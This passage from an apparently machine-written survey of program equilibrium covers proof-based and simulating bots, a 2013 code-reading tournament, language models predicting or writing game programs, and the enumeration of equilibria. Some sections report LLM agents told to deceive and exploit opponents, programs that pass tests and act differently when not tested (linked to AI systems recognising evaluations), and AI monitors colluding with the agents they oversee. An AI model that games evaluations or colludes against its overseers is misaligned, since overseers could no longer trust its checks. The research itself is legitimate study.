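| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |

Under transposition, CupodBot's twin is DupocBot and CIMCIC's twin is DIMDID. A result for this match would therefore also give the result for another of the nine, DupocBot against DIMDID, with the actions exchanged.

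### Reporting one outcome and testing the other

For each undecided pair, the Lean library contains a theorem that states the outcome if a certificate fits and the outcome if none does. An outcome matrix needs a single entry per pair, so Duclaux and colleagues print the outcome that holds when no certificate fits. They label this a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it. They also repeat their experiments with the other outcomes. In the base library of eight programs, the choice affects only DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot. DupocBot exploits both if certificates do not fit and cooperates with both if they do. Fully cooperative equilibria exist in either case.

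The convention agrees with the theory of unbounded agents. Hand calculations on the chain of worlds give the printed outcome for all nine pairs, if the calculations for matches with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot use the known answer instead of comparing texts.

Testing the two extremes leaves out mixed cases, where a certificate fits in one match but not in another, or at some budgets but not at others. No theorem so far excludes these cases. If someone proved a lower bound showing that, for all large n, every proof of Con(n) is clearly longer than n symbols, the printed outcomes would be correct for all nine pairs.

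## Simulating or predicting the opponent instead of proving

A program that reads its opponent's code can run the code to see which action it outputs, or give the code to a predictor such as a language model. Neither method requires a proof, so both apply to programs that are hard to reason about formally, such as large neural networks.

### Ending the loop

The simplest simulating program runs its opponent's code with its own code as input and copies the resulting action. This works if only one player does it. If both do, program A runs program B, which runs A, which runs B, and so on. Each run needs an action from the run it started before it can return its own, so neither program halts.

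In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld ended the loop with a random choice. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and take the same action.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. It has 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, made up of the real run and 19 simulations. Fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100 runs. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate.

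To see why neither player gains by switching, suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability p. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own costs 1. The player who switched therefore expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

With ε = 0.05 this is 0.15 + 1.85p, so always cooperating earns 2 and always defecting earns 0.15. The payoff increases with p whenever ε is below 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the corresponding condition for two players with different values of ε. Neither value may be above 2/3, and at least one must be above zero, which is sufficient because one player's random stops end the chain.

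Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. A smaller ε makes it safer but slower.

| ε | Average number of runs in a chain | DefectBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random stop corresponds to the first round. Any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can be turned into a program for the one-shot game in the same way, and the program is as exploitable as the original strategy.

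In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Daniel Filan (2026) found the long chains of simulations wasteful, since a proof of cooperation by Löb's theorem does not get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognize some opponents and skip the simulations. When ε-grounded FairBot meets a copy of itself, every run either cooperates outright or copies a run that cooperates, so the compiler could return "cooperate" at once.

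Filan also objected that the program cooperates with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot was designed not to do. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a fault. An opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Exploiting CooperateBot then gains a little if the opponent submitted CooperateBot, but loses the opponent's cooperation if it submitted the other program. However, he agreed that in a tournament most programs that always cooperate are naive entries, and that exploiting them is worthwhile.

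### Attempts to avoid nested simulation

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* looks for a way to test an opponent without starting a chain of simulations. The first attempt runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The opponent can easily cheat this test because it can see that it is facing CooperateBot, cooperate there, and defect in the real match.

In the second attempt, the testing program edits its opponent's code, replacing any simulation of itself with "cooperate". An analyser then checks whether the edited code can still defect. ε-grounded FairBot passes because both of its branches now cooperate. But the testing program contains no such simulation to replace, so when it plays a copy of itself, the analyser reaches no conclusion and both copies defect.

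Time limits cause trouble for either approach. For example, a program might simulate its opponent for one second and defect if the simulation has not finished. It passes the edited-code test, because the edit removes the slow part, but it may still run out of time and defect in the real match. It can also run out of time against ε-grounded FairBot.

### Three or more players

With more players, a program may want to simulate several opponents. If each run that does not stop starts m simulations, the expected number of simulations grows by a factor of m(1 − ε) at each level. The expected total number of runs is

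1 + m(1 − ε) + (m(1 − ε))² + …

which is finite only if m(1 − ε) is below 1. In a three-player game where each program simulates both of the others, m = 2, so ε has to be above 1/2. A program with such a high ε cooperates more than half the time whatever its opponents do. With ε = 0.05 the factor is 1.9, and the tenth level alone has an expected 613 simulations.

The programs may also fail to halt. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when m = 2 and ε is below 1/2, a run halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, this means about 95% or more of runs never halt.

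One remedy is to simulate a single opponent chosen at random, which brings m back to 1. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. With ε = 0.05, if one player always defects, each of the others defects about 90% of the time. The player who always defects gains 1 by keeping 2 instead of giving 1 to everyone, but loses about 1.81 because the others usually defect too.

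In other games, a player needs to know who defected first. In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8, and player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 from one to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may have simulated player 3, seen a defection and retaliated. Player 1 can't tell which to punish, so programs that simulate only one opponent can't reach the cooperative equilibrium.

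### Simulating a repeated game

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations in advance. In the simplest version, all programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program works as follows.

1. Count the numbers in the sequence before the first one below ε. Call this count T, the program's time step.
2. If T = 0, take an opening action.
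3. Otherwise, simulate every program, including a copy of itself, at each time step from 0 to T − 1. To put a program at an earlier time step, give it the sequence with some numbers removed from the front.
4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game and choose an action from it. For example, cooperate if nobody has defected, and otherwise punish whoever defected first.

Every simulation is at an earlier time step than the program that started it, so the nesting is at most T levels deep and the programs halt. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, just as a player in a repeated game that may end at any time doesn't know which round is the last.

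The number of simulations can still be very large. With n programs, a run at time step T leads to (n + 1)ᵀ runs in total, counting itself. For three programs and T = 10, this is about a million. Nearly all of these are repeats, because each of the ten time steps has only three distinct simulations. Storing each result and reusing it, a technique called memoization, reduces the number to 30. Cooper and colleagues proved that without memoization, the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2. They also proved that with memoization, it grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the rule in step 4 is itself fast to compute.

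With the shared sequence, these programs can sustain nearly all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can, without depending on the exact text of anyone's code. Any payoffs that the players could reach by acting on a common random signal can arise in an equilibrium, provided each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

Without a shared sequence, each program draws its own time step, and some equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first two pirates to defect, in numerical order, get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do, all three get 9.

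Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and makes the same choice in every simulation the others run. The others then detect the defection at most 3/4 of the time. Since their random numbers are separate from pirate 1's, they sometimes punish when pirate 1 is cooperating and sometimes fail to punish a real defection. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average if they punish by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they punish by defecting. Both are better than 10, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium. With a shared sequence, the others' simulations use the same random numbers as the real pirate 1, and cooperation by all three is an equilibrium again.

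Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, however sophisticated, cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof assumes that no program punishes others by refusing to halt. A pirate can choose a depth that its simulations reach at least 3/4 of the time, and defect whenever they reach it. The others detect this only if their own simulations go deeper, and they cannot all do so often enough to make every such deviation unprofitable.

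The difficulty does not arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Private randomness is enough in such games, including the one with players 2 and 3. A defector in that game gains 5 but, if caught, loses 3 to the other player's retaliation and 3 to player 1's punishment, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below 1/6.

Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. In a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player is fair, player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 does best by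 always being fair. The extra simulation doesn't prevent the programs from halting, because player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone.

### Simulators and provers together

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* examines whether players who chose different methods would still cooperate. Let g be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, and f the statement that the proof-based FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot.

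1. By FairBot's definition, □g → f.
2. If f holds, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether it stops at random or copies FairBot. So f → g.
3. Together these give □g → g, and PA can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves g.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot does too.

CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, needs only line 2 and so cooperates without Löb's theorem.

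PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. If PrudentBot instead requires a defection probability of at least θ, the two cooperate exactly when θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate at a threshold of 0.95, but at a threshold of 1, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of these programs.

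PA has no built-in notion of chance, so the note treats a random program as a deterministic one that also receives an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program stops when the first n bits are all zero. The proofs then need only two cases, depending on whether those bits are all zero.

These results are ordinary written proofs that ignore limits on proof length. In practice, a simulator that meets a proof-searching program has to run the search. With ε = 0.05 it does so in 95% of matches, so against DupocBot it has to do the computation that makes DupocBot impractical.

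### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the online forum LessWrong for programs that could read each other's code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code, had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect), and played each other entry once. A program that returned neither letter was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if that program had defected. This rule was meant to stop anyone from gaining by crashing or by making an opponent crash.

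*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A commenter then ran the tournament 100 more times, and the order changed.

| Entrant | Behaviour | Tournament score | Mean score in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, with equal chances | 38 | 32.03 |
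| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, with equal chances | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Meant to copy opponents by simulation, but defected in every match of the tournament | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with programs that always cooperate, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |

The single run was too noisy to rank the entries. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the tournament, but about 26.1 each in the reruns.

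Entrants had discussed a program like ε-grounded FairBot beforehand, under the name MimicBot. The entrant selbram wrote a version with an extra check on how the opponent reproduced its own code, and expected many more entries to copy by simulation, but few did. Several programs searched for particular words in the opponent's code. One of them cooperated with selbram's defecting program because that program's code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own text.

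Quinn's entry won the reruns partly by wasting time, because an opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. This lowered a competitor's score without raising Quinn's, which helps in a contest with one winner but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. The tournament therefore rewarded different behaviour from the game that program equilibrium describes.

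The same problem appeared in a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, which Filan entered. Programs were short JavaScript functions, and many again searched the opponent's text for a fixed phrase. Each person could submit three programs. Filan realized afterwards that the best plan was to write two programs that cooperated with the third and defected against everyone else.

### Language models as predictors

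A language model can estimate what a program will do from its code, without running it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well models do this on SPARC, a benchmark of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each program, the model predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

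They tested three versions of the code: the original, one with the class names replaced by neutral labels, and one with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The last version removes hints such as a strategy's name but keeps its logic. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
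| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Accuracy dropped only a little without the names, so the better models were following the program's logic rather than recognizing a familiar name. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the figures don't show what models can do now.

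The task is also easier than the one a player faces in a program game. The opponent in SPARC never reads code, so the predictor does not have to work out what the opponent predicts about it. A computer can find the right answer by running the program for ten rounds.

Even an imperfect predictor could support cooperation. Suppose that a program cooperates when a model predicts that its opponent will, and that the model is right with probability a whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs used above, the opponent's expected payoff is 3a − 1 if it cooperates and 3(1 − a) if it defects. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if a is above 2/3. At 88% accuracy, the expected payoffs are 1.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting.

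This calculation assumes that errors are random, but an opponent can cause them deliberately. An opponent with access to the same model can try out many defecting programs and submit one that the model wrongly predicts will cooperate. That program then gets 3 in every match, however high the model's average accuracy. So a prediction, unlike DupocBot's proof, does not guarantee that a program is safe to cooperate with. Lean's kernel catches mistakes in a proof written by a language model, but the only way to check a prediction is to run the program or prove what it does.

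A finished simulation establishes more than a prediction but less than a proof. It shows what the opponent does for one set of random numbers. That settles the opponent's action in this match if the opponent is deterministic, but otherwise it is only one sample, as the trust game illustrates.

### Language models as authors of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write the programs. Two agents submitted Python code to play ten rounds of a game, saw the results and each other's code, and then rewrote their own. This continued for ten submissions, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each pairing. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

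They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first submission and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, but they did so when they rewrote their programs, and these increasingly relied on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, it became more complex, and one agent wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the best result.

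Agents of all three kinds generally earned most against the cooperative ones, which suggests moderate exploitation. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. They attempted exploitation most often, but this finding depends on how GPT-4o, another language model, classified the tactics in each program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful kinds of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. They describe the results as approximate program equilibria. The evidence for this is limited, because the model compares only three sets of instructions, while in a program equilibrium no player can gain by submitting any other program.

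In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turned the rewriting into an optimization procedure. In machine learning, an agent would benefit from knowing the other agents' policies, but those policies are millions of numbers in a neural network that no other agent can interpret. Lin, Zhu and colleagues replaced the networks with readable code and used a language model to respond to it.

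1. Hold the other agents' code fixed.
2. Have the model write or revise one agent's code in response.
3. Play the game with the new code and run unit tests, which check that the code works without errors.
4. Turn the payoffs and test results into written feedback, and have the model revise the code again.
5. Move on to the next agent.

Lin and colleagues report that the procedure solved several standard coordination games and a grid-world task called Level-Based Foraging, in which agents must cooperate. Coordination games are a mild test because players mainly need to choose compatible actions and have little reason to exploit each other. The unit tests catch code that crashes but don't check whether a better response exists. If the procedure stops changing the programs, that shows only that the language model found no improvement.

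## Computing equilibria among programs

An outcome matrix shows what each pair of programs does, but not which program a player should submit, because the best choice depends on what the other player might submit. For example, CupodBot gets 2 against TitForTatBot but is exploited by DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the actions in their matrix with payoffs, which turned it into an ordinary game whose moves are programs. An algorithm can then list the game's Nash equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random.

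### A game with three programs

The table below shows the row player's payoff for each pairing of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot (with a large proof budget), using the same game payoffs as before.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two DefectBots form an equilibrium, and so do two DupocBots. There are also infinitely many mixed equilibria. If the opponent submits CooperateBot with probability c and DupocBot otherwise, CooperateBot and DupocBot both earn 2, and DefectBot earns 3c. Nobody gains by submitting DefectBot when c is at most 2/3, so any two such mixtures, one for each player, form an equilibrium.

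When a game has infinitely many equilibria, a program can't list them all, but it can list the corners of each set of equilibria, called extreme equilibria. The rest are mixtures of these. Duclaux and colleagues found the extreme equilibria with lrsNash, an algorithm built on David Avis's program lrs, which finds the corners of a shape defined by linear inequalities. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains the underlying geometry.

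1. Add a constant to every payoff so that all are positive. This changes no one's best choice.
2. Divide each mixed strategy's probabilities by the highest payoff an opponent can get against it. The rescaled strategies lie on the boundary of a shape defined by two sets of inequalities: no weight is negative, and no opposing program earns more than 1.
3. List the corners of one player's shape. At each corner, record which programs the player leaves unused and which opposing programs are best responses.
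4. For each corner, search the other player's shape for corners that complete an equilibrium. Every program must be either unused by its player or a best response to the other player's strategy.
5. Rescale the matching corners so that their weights add up to 1 again.

In the three-program game, adding 2 makes every payoff positive. If c, d and p are the weights on CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, the inequalities are 4c + d + 4p ≤ 1, 5c + 2d + 2p ≤ 1 and 4c + 2d + 4p ≤ 1, and no weight may be negative. The region they define has four corners, not counting the point where all weights are zero, which is not a strategy.

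| Corner (c, d, p) | Strategy | Best responses to it |
|---|---|---|
| (1/5, 0, 0) | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
| (0, 1/2, 0) | DefectBot | DefectBot, DupocBot |
| (0, 0, 1/4) | DupocBot | CooperateBot, DupocBot |
| (1/6, 0, 1/12) | CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3 | all three |

The game is symmetric, so both players have the same corners. CooperateBot alone matches nothing, because its only best response is DefectBot, and CooperateBot is not a best response to DefectBot. DefectBot matches only itself, which gives one equilibrium with mutual defection. The last two strategies match themselves and each other, which gives four equilibria with mutual cooperation. The game therefore has five extreme equilibria.

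The algorithm uses exact fractions because small rounding errors can remove an equilibrium. If it rounded 2/3 to 0.6667, DefectBot would earn 2.0001 against the last strategy and become the only best response.

### Eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues ran lrsNash on their base library of eight programs and found 21 extreme equilibria in three separate groups. Within a group, each player can use any of the listed strategies.

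| Strategies | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot; CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; TitForTatBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DupocBot 1/9 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| DefectBot; DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both players give DupocBot a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. The bound follows from the outcome matrix. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t that of TitForTatBot. DefectBot's expected payoff is 3c, because only CooperateBot cooperates with it. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so its expected payoff is 2c + 3t. Neither payoff can exceed 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, or a player would switch.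 c + t is therefore at most 8/9, reached when c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, EBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits EBot. The probabilities balance these gains and losses so that each of the three programs has an expected payoff of 3/2.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

The list of equilibria includes both full cooperation and full defection, and does not show which one players would arrive at. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a model of a large population in which programs meet at random and the more successful ones spread. If xᵢ is the share of program i, its rate of change is

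xᵢ × (payoff of program i − average payoff in the population).

In the three-program game with equal shares, CooperateBot and DefectBot each earn 1 and DupocBot earns 4/3. The average is 10/9, so DupocBot spreads and the other two decline. DefectBot's earnings come entirely from CooperateBot, so they fall as CooperateBot becomes rarer.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting populations for the eight-program library, and all of them reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together in 955 runs. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%.

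These results assume that DupocBot exploits DBot and EBot, but the outcomes of both matches depend on an open question about proof length. If DupocBot cooperates with both instead, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection after a billion units of simulated time.

Those 41 runs may have been too short. A DupocBot surrounded by DefectBots earns something only when it meets another DupocBot. If DupocBots make up a share p of the population, each earns about 2p, so their share grows by about 2p² per unit of time and takes about 1/(2p) units to become large. From a starting share of one in ten billion, that takes about five billion units. A real population with so few DupocBots might lose them all, but in the equation a share never falls to exactly zero.

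The equation also leaves out chance fluctuations. Once every program in a population cooperates, all earn 2 and the shares stop changing. In a real population, CooperateBot's share could drift above 2/3, and DefectBot could then invade. So the runs don't show that cooperation would last once these populations reach it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the same equation with average payoffs from ten runs of each pairing, so their results include sampling error. Except for the undecided pairs, the payoffs of Duclaux and colleagues follow from theorems and so have no sampling error.

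### Programs with partial knowledge

The programs described so far read their opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that know less. Instead of the code, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which gives a probability for each program in the library. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. With full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the submitted program. With no transparency, every program produces the same belief.

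Each program needs a version that can act on a belief about its opponent. For each possible opponent, this version computes what it would do if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a fixed number α, called its caution. Suppose a belief gives DupocBot a probability of 0.75 and DefectBot 0.25. DupocBot's new version cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if it is 0.8. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, since it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

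Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, so partial knowledge makes no difference to these outcomes. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, some program produces the same belief in the opponent and takes that action.

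In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other. One player can switch to a program that defects but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's program receives the same belief and still cooperates, so the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2.

If players can test a program on certain inputs but cannot read its code, a player may be able to deviate by submitting a program that passes the tests and behaves differently on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. They connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognize when someone is evaluating them.

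### A threshold for cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the eight programs know. A belief assigned the most probability to the true opponent and less to programs that differed more from it. They measured difference in two ways: by the number of opponents against which two programs act differently, and by the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length.

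The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits. The researchers listed the equilibria and ran the population model at each level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

With caution 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 has mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency level tested at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

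| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At these caution levels, a simulated population reaches full cooperation if and only if it is at or above the threshold. Most populations below the threshold end in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges, when beliefs are based on behaviour, they cycle among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot and cooperate about 20% of the time.

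The change is sudden because a program changes its action only when a total crosses α, even though the probabilities change smoothly with transparency. The outcome matrix and its equilibria therefore change in jumps. The change might be more gradual if a program's probability of cooperating rose with its belief.

The theorem about undetectable deviations does not explain the defection below the threshold. The eight programs all differ from one another in both behaviour and code, so each produces a different belief at any transparency above zero. The opponent's program could in principle distinguish them, but its rule responds only to differences that move a total across α.

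The single threshold also depends on how the undecided matches turn out. If DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, separated by ranges with none. Duclaux and colleagues do not claim a threshold in that case, and they leave open whether more transparency helps cooperation in general.

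The motivation is AI oversight, in which some AI agents check the work of others. In that setting, cooperation between the agents would be collusion, and a designer could try to prevent it by limiting what the agents know about each other.

### Changing the library

Every equilibrium described here is relative to a chosen library of programs. No player can gain by switching to another program in the library, but a program outside it might do better. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with full transparency for three other libraries.

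| Library | Programs | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base library without CupodBot | 7 | 21 | 100% |
| Base library | 8 | 21 | 100% |
| Base library with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 10 | 35 | 97.5% |
| All of these with CIMCIC and DIMDID | 12 | 69 | 100% |

In all four libraries, the equilibria form three groups, with mutual cooperation probabilities of 1, 11/18 and 0. The population results are less stable. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot but cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. In 23 of the 1,000 runs with ten programs, the population was still at full defection after a billion units of time. CIMCIC acts like DupocBot against the base library, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it, so adding CIMCIC restores full cooperation.

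The four libraries are a limited test because they overlap heavily and all contain DupocBot. Without DupocBot, the other seven programs of the base library have no fully cooperative equilibrium. The outcome matrix shows that if both players always cooperated, at least one would have to choose only from CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. The opponent could then get 3 with DefectBot if that player always submitted CooperateBot, or more than 2 with OBot if that player ever submitted one of the other three.

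Adding a program can also remove equilibria. In the three-program game with no limit on proof length, where FairBot replaces DupocBot, CooperateBot can have a probability of up to 2/3 in equilibrium. Once PrudentBot is added, CooperateBot is in no equilibrium. PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot, so it earns more than 2 against any mixture of the two that includes CooperateBot.

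Two DupocBots with a large enough proof budget are in equilibrium whatever other programs the library contains, and so are two DefectBots. A strictly dominated program always does worse than some other program or mixture of programs, so adding one to any library changes no equilibria. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* reports many cooperative equilibria in its own library of nine programs.

### The cost of listing every equilibrium

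The amount of computation lrsNash does depends mainly on the number of corners, which can grow exponentially. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) gives a formula for the largest possible number of corners when both players have the same number of programs.

| Programs | Most corners possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 660 |
| 12 | 24,752 |
| 20 | about 40 million |
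| 30 | about 460 billion |

The number of corners grows roughly as 2.6ⁿ for n programs. Von Stengel notes that a simpler method, which tests every pair of sets of programs the players might use, needs about 4ⁿ tests. Ickstadt and colleagues constructed games in which almost every corner belongs to an equilibrium, so no algorithm that lists all equilibria can be much faster than lrsNash in general. Their games need very precise payoffs and are unlikely to arise in practice.

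But simple programs can also produce a very long list of equilibria. For example, n versions of CliqueBot might differ only in a comment. Each cooperates with its own copy and defects against the rest, so each player's payoff is 2 if both submit the same version and 0 otherwise. Every non-empty set of versions gives an equilibrium in which both players choose each version in the set with equal probability. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or more than a million for 20 versions.

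Existing software handles games of moderate size. Savani maintains an online solver, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, that accepts up to 15 strategies per player. *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* describes another exact algorithm and applies it to random games with up to 29 strategies per player.

For larger libraries, the Lemke-Howson algorithm can find a single equilibrium without listing all the corners, although it too can take exponentially many steps. That equilibrium may be mutual defection, even if the game also has cooperative ones. Replicator dynamics needs only the payoff matrix and takes about n² operations per step, but it finds only the equilibria that the simulated populations reach. In the eight-program library, the replicator runs alone would have missed mutual defection and the partly cooperative equilibrium.

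## Comparing decision theories by machine

The outcome matrices and equilibria described so far compare programs, which are narrower than decision theories. DupocBot is a fixed rule for one game, while a decision theory returns an action for any problem in some large class. Comparing two theories by machine requires formal definitions of both, problems that both can take as input, and a measure of success. Most attempts concern causal and evidential decision theory.

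### Calculating causal and evidential values

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, defined both theories for an agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and released Python code for their calculations. For a single choice, the user supplies four things:

- the hidden states, such as "the closed box is full", with a probability for each
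- the probability that the agent takes each action in each hidden state
- the probability of each result, given the hidden state and the action
- the utility of each result

The second item is a model of the agent's own behaviour. If an action is more likely in one hidden state than in another, taking it is evidence about which state holds.

For each action a, the calculation averages over the hidden states s:

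evidential value of a = sum over s of P(s | a) × (expected utility of a in s)

causal value of a = sum over s of P(s) × (expected utility of a in s)

The theories differ only in these weights. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. The agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 if the box is full and two-boxes with probability 0.99 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

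| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
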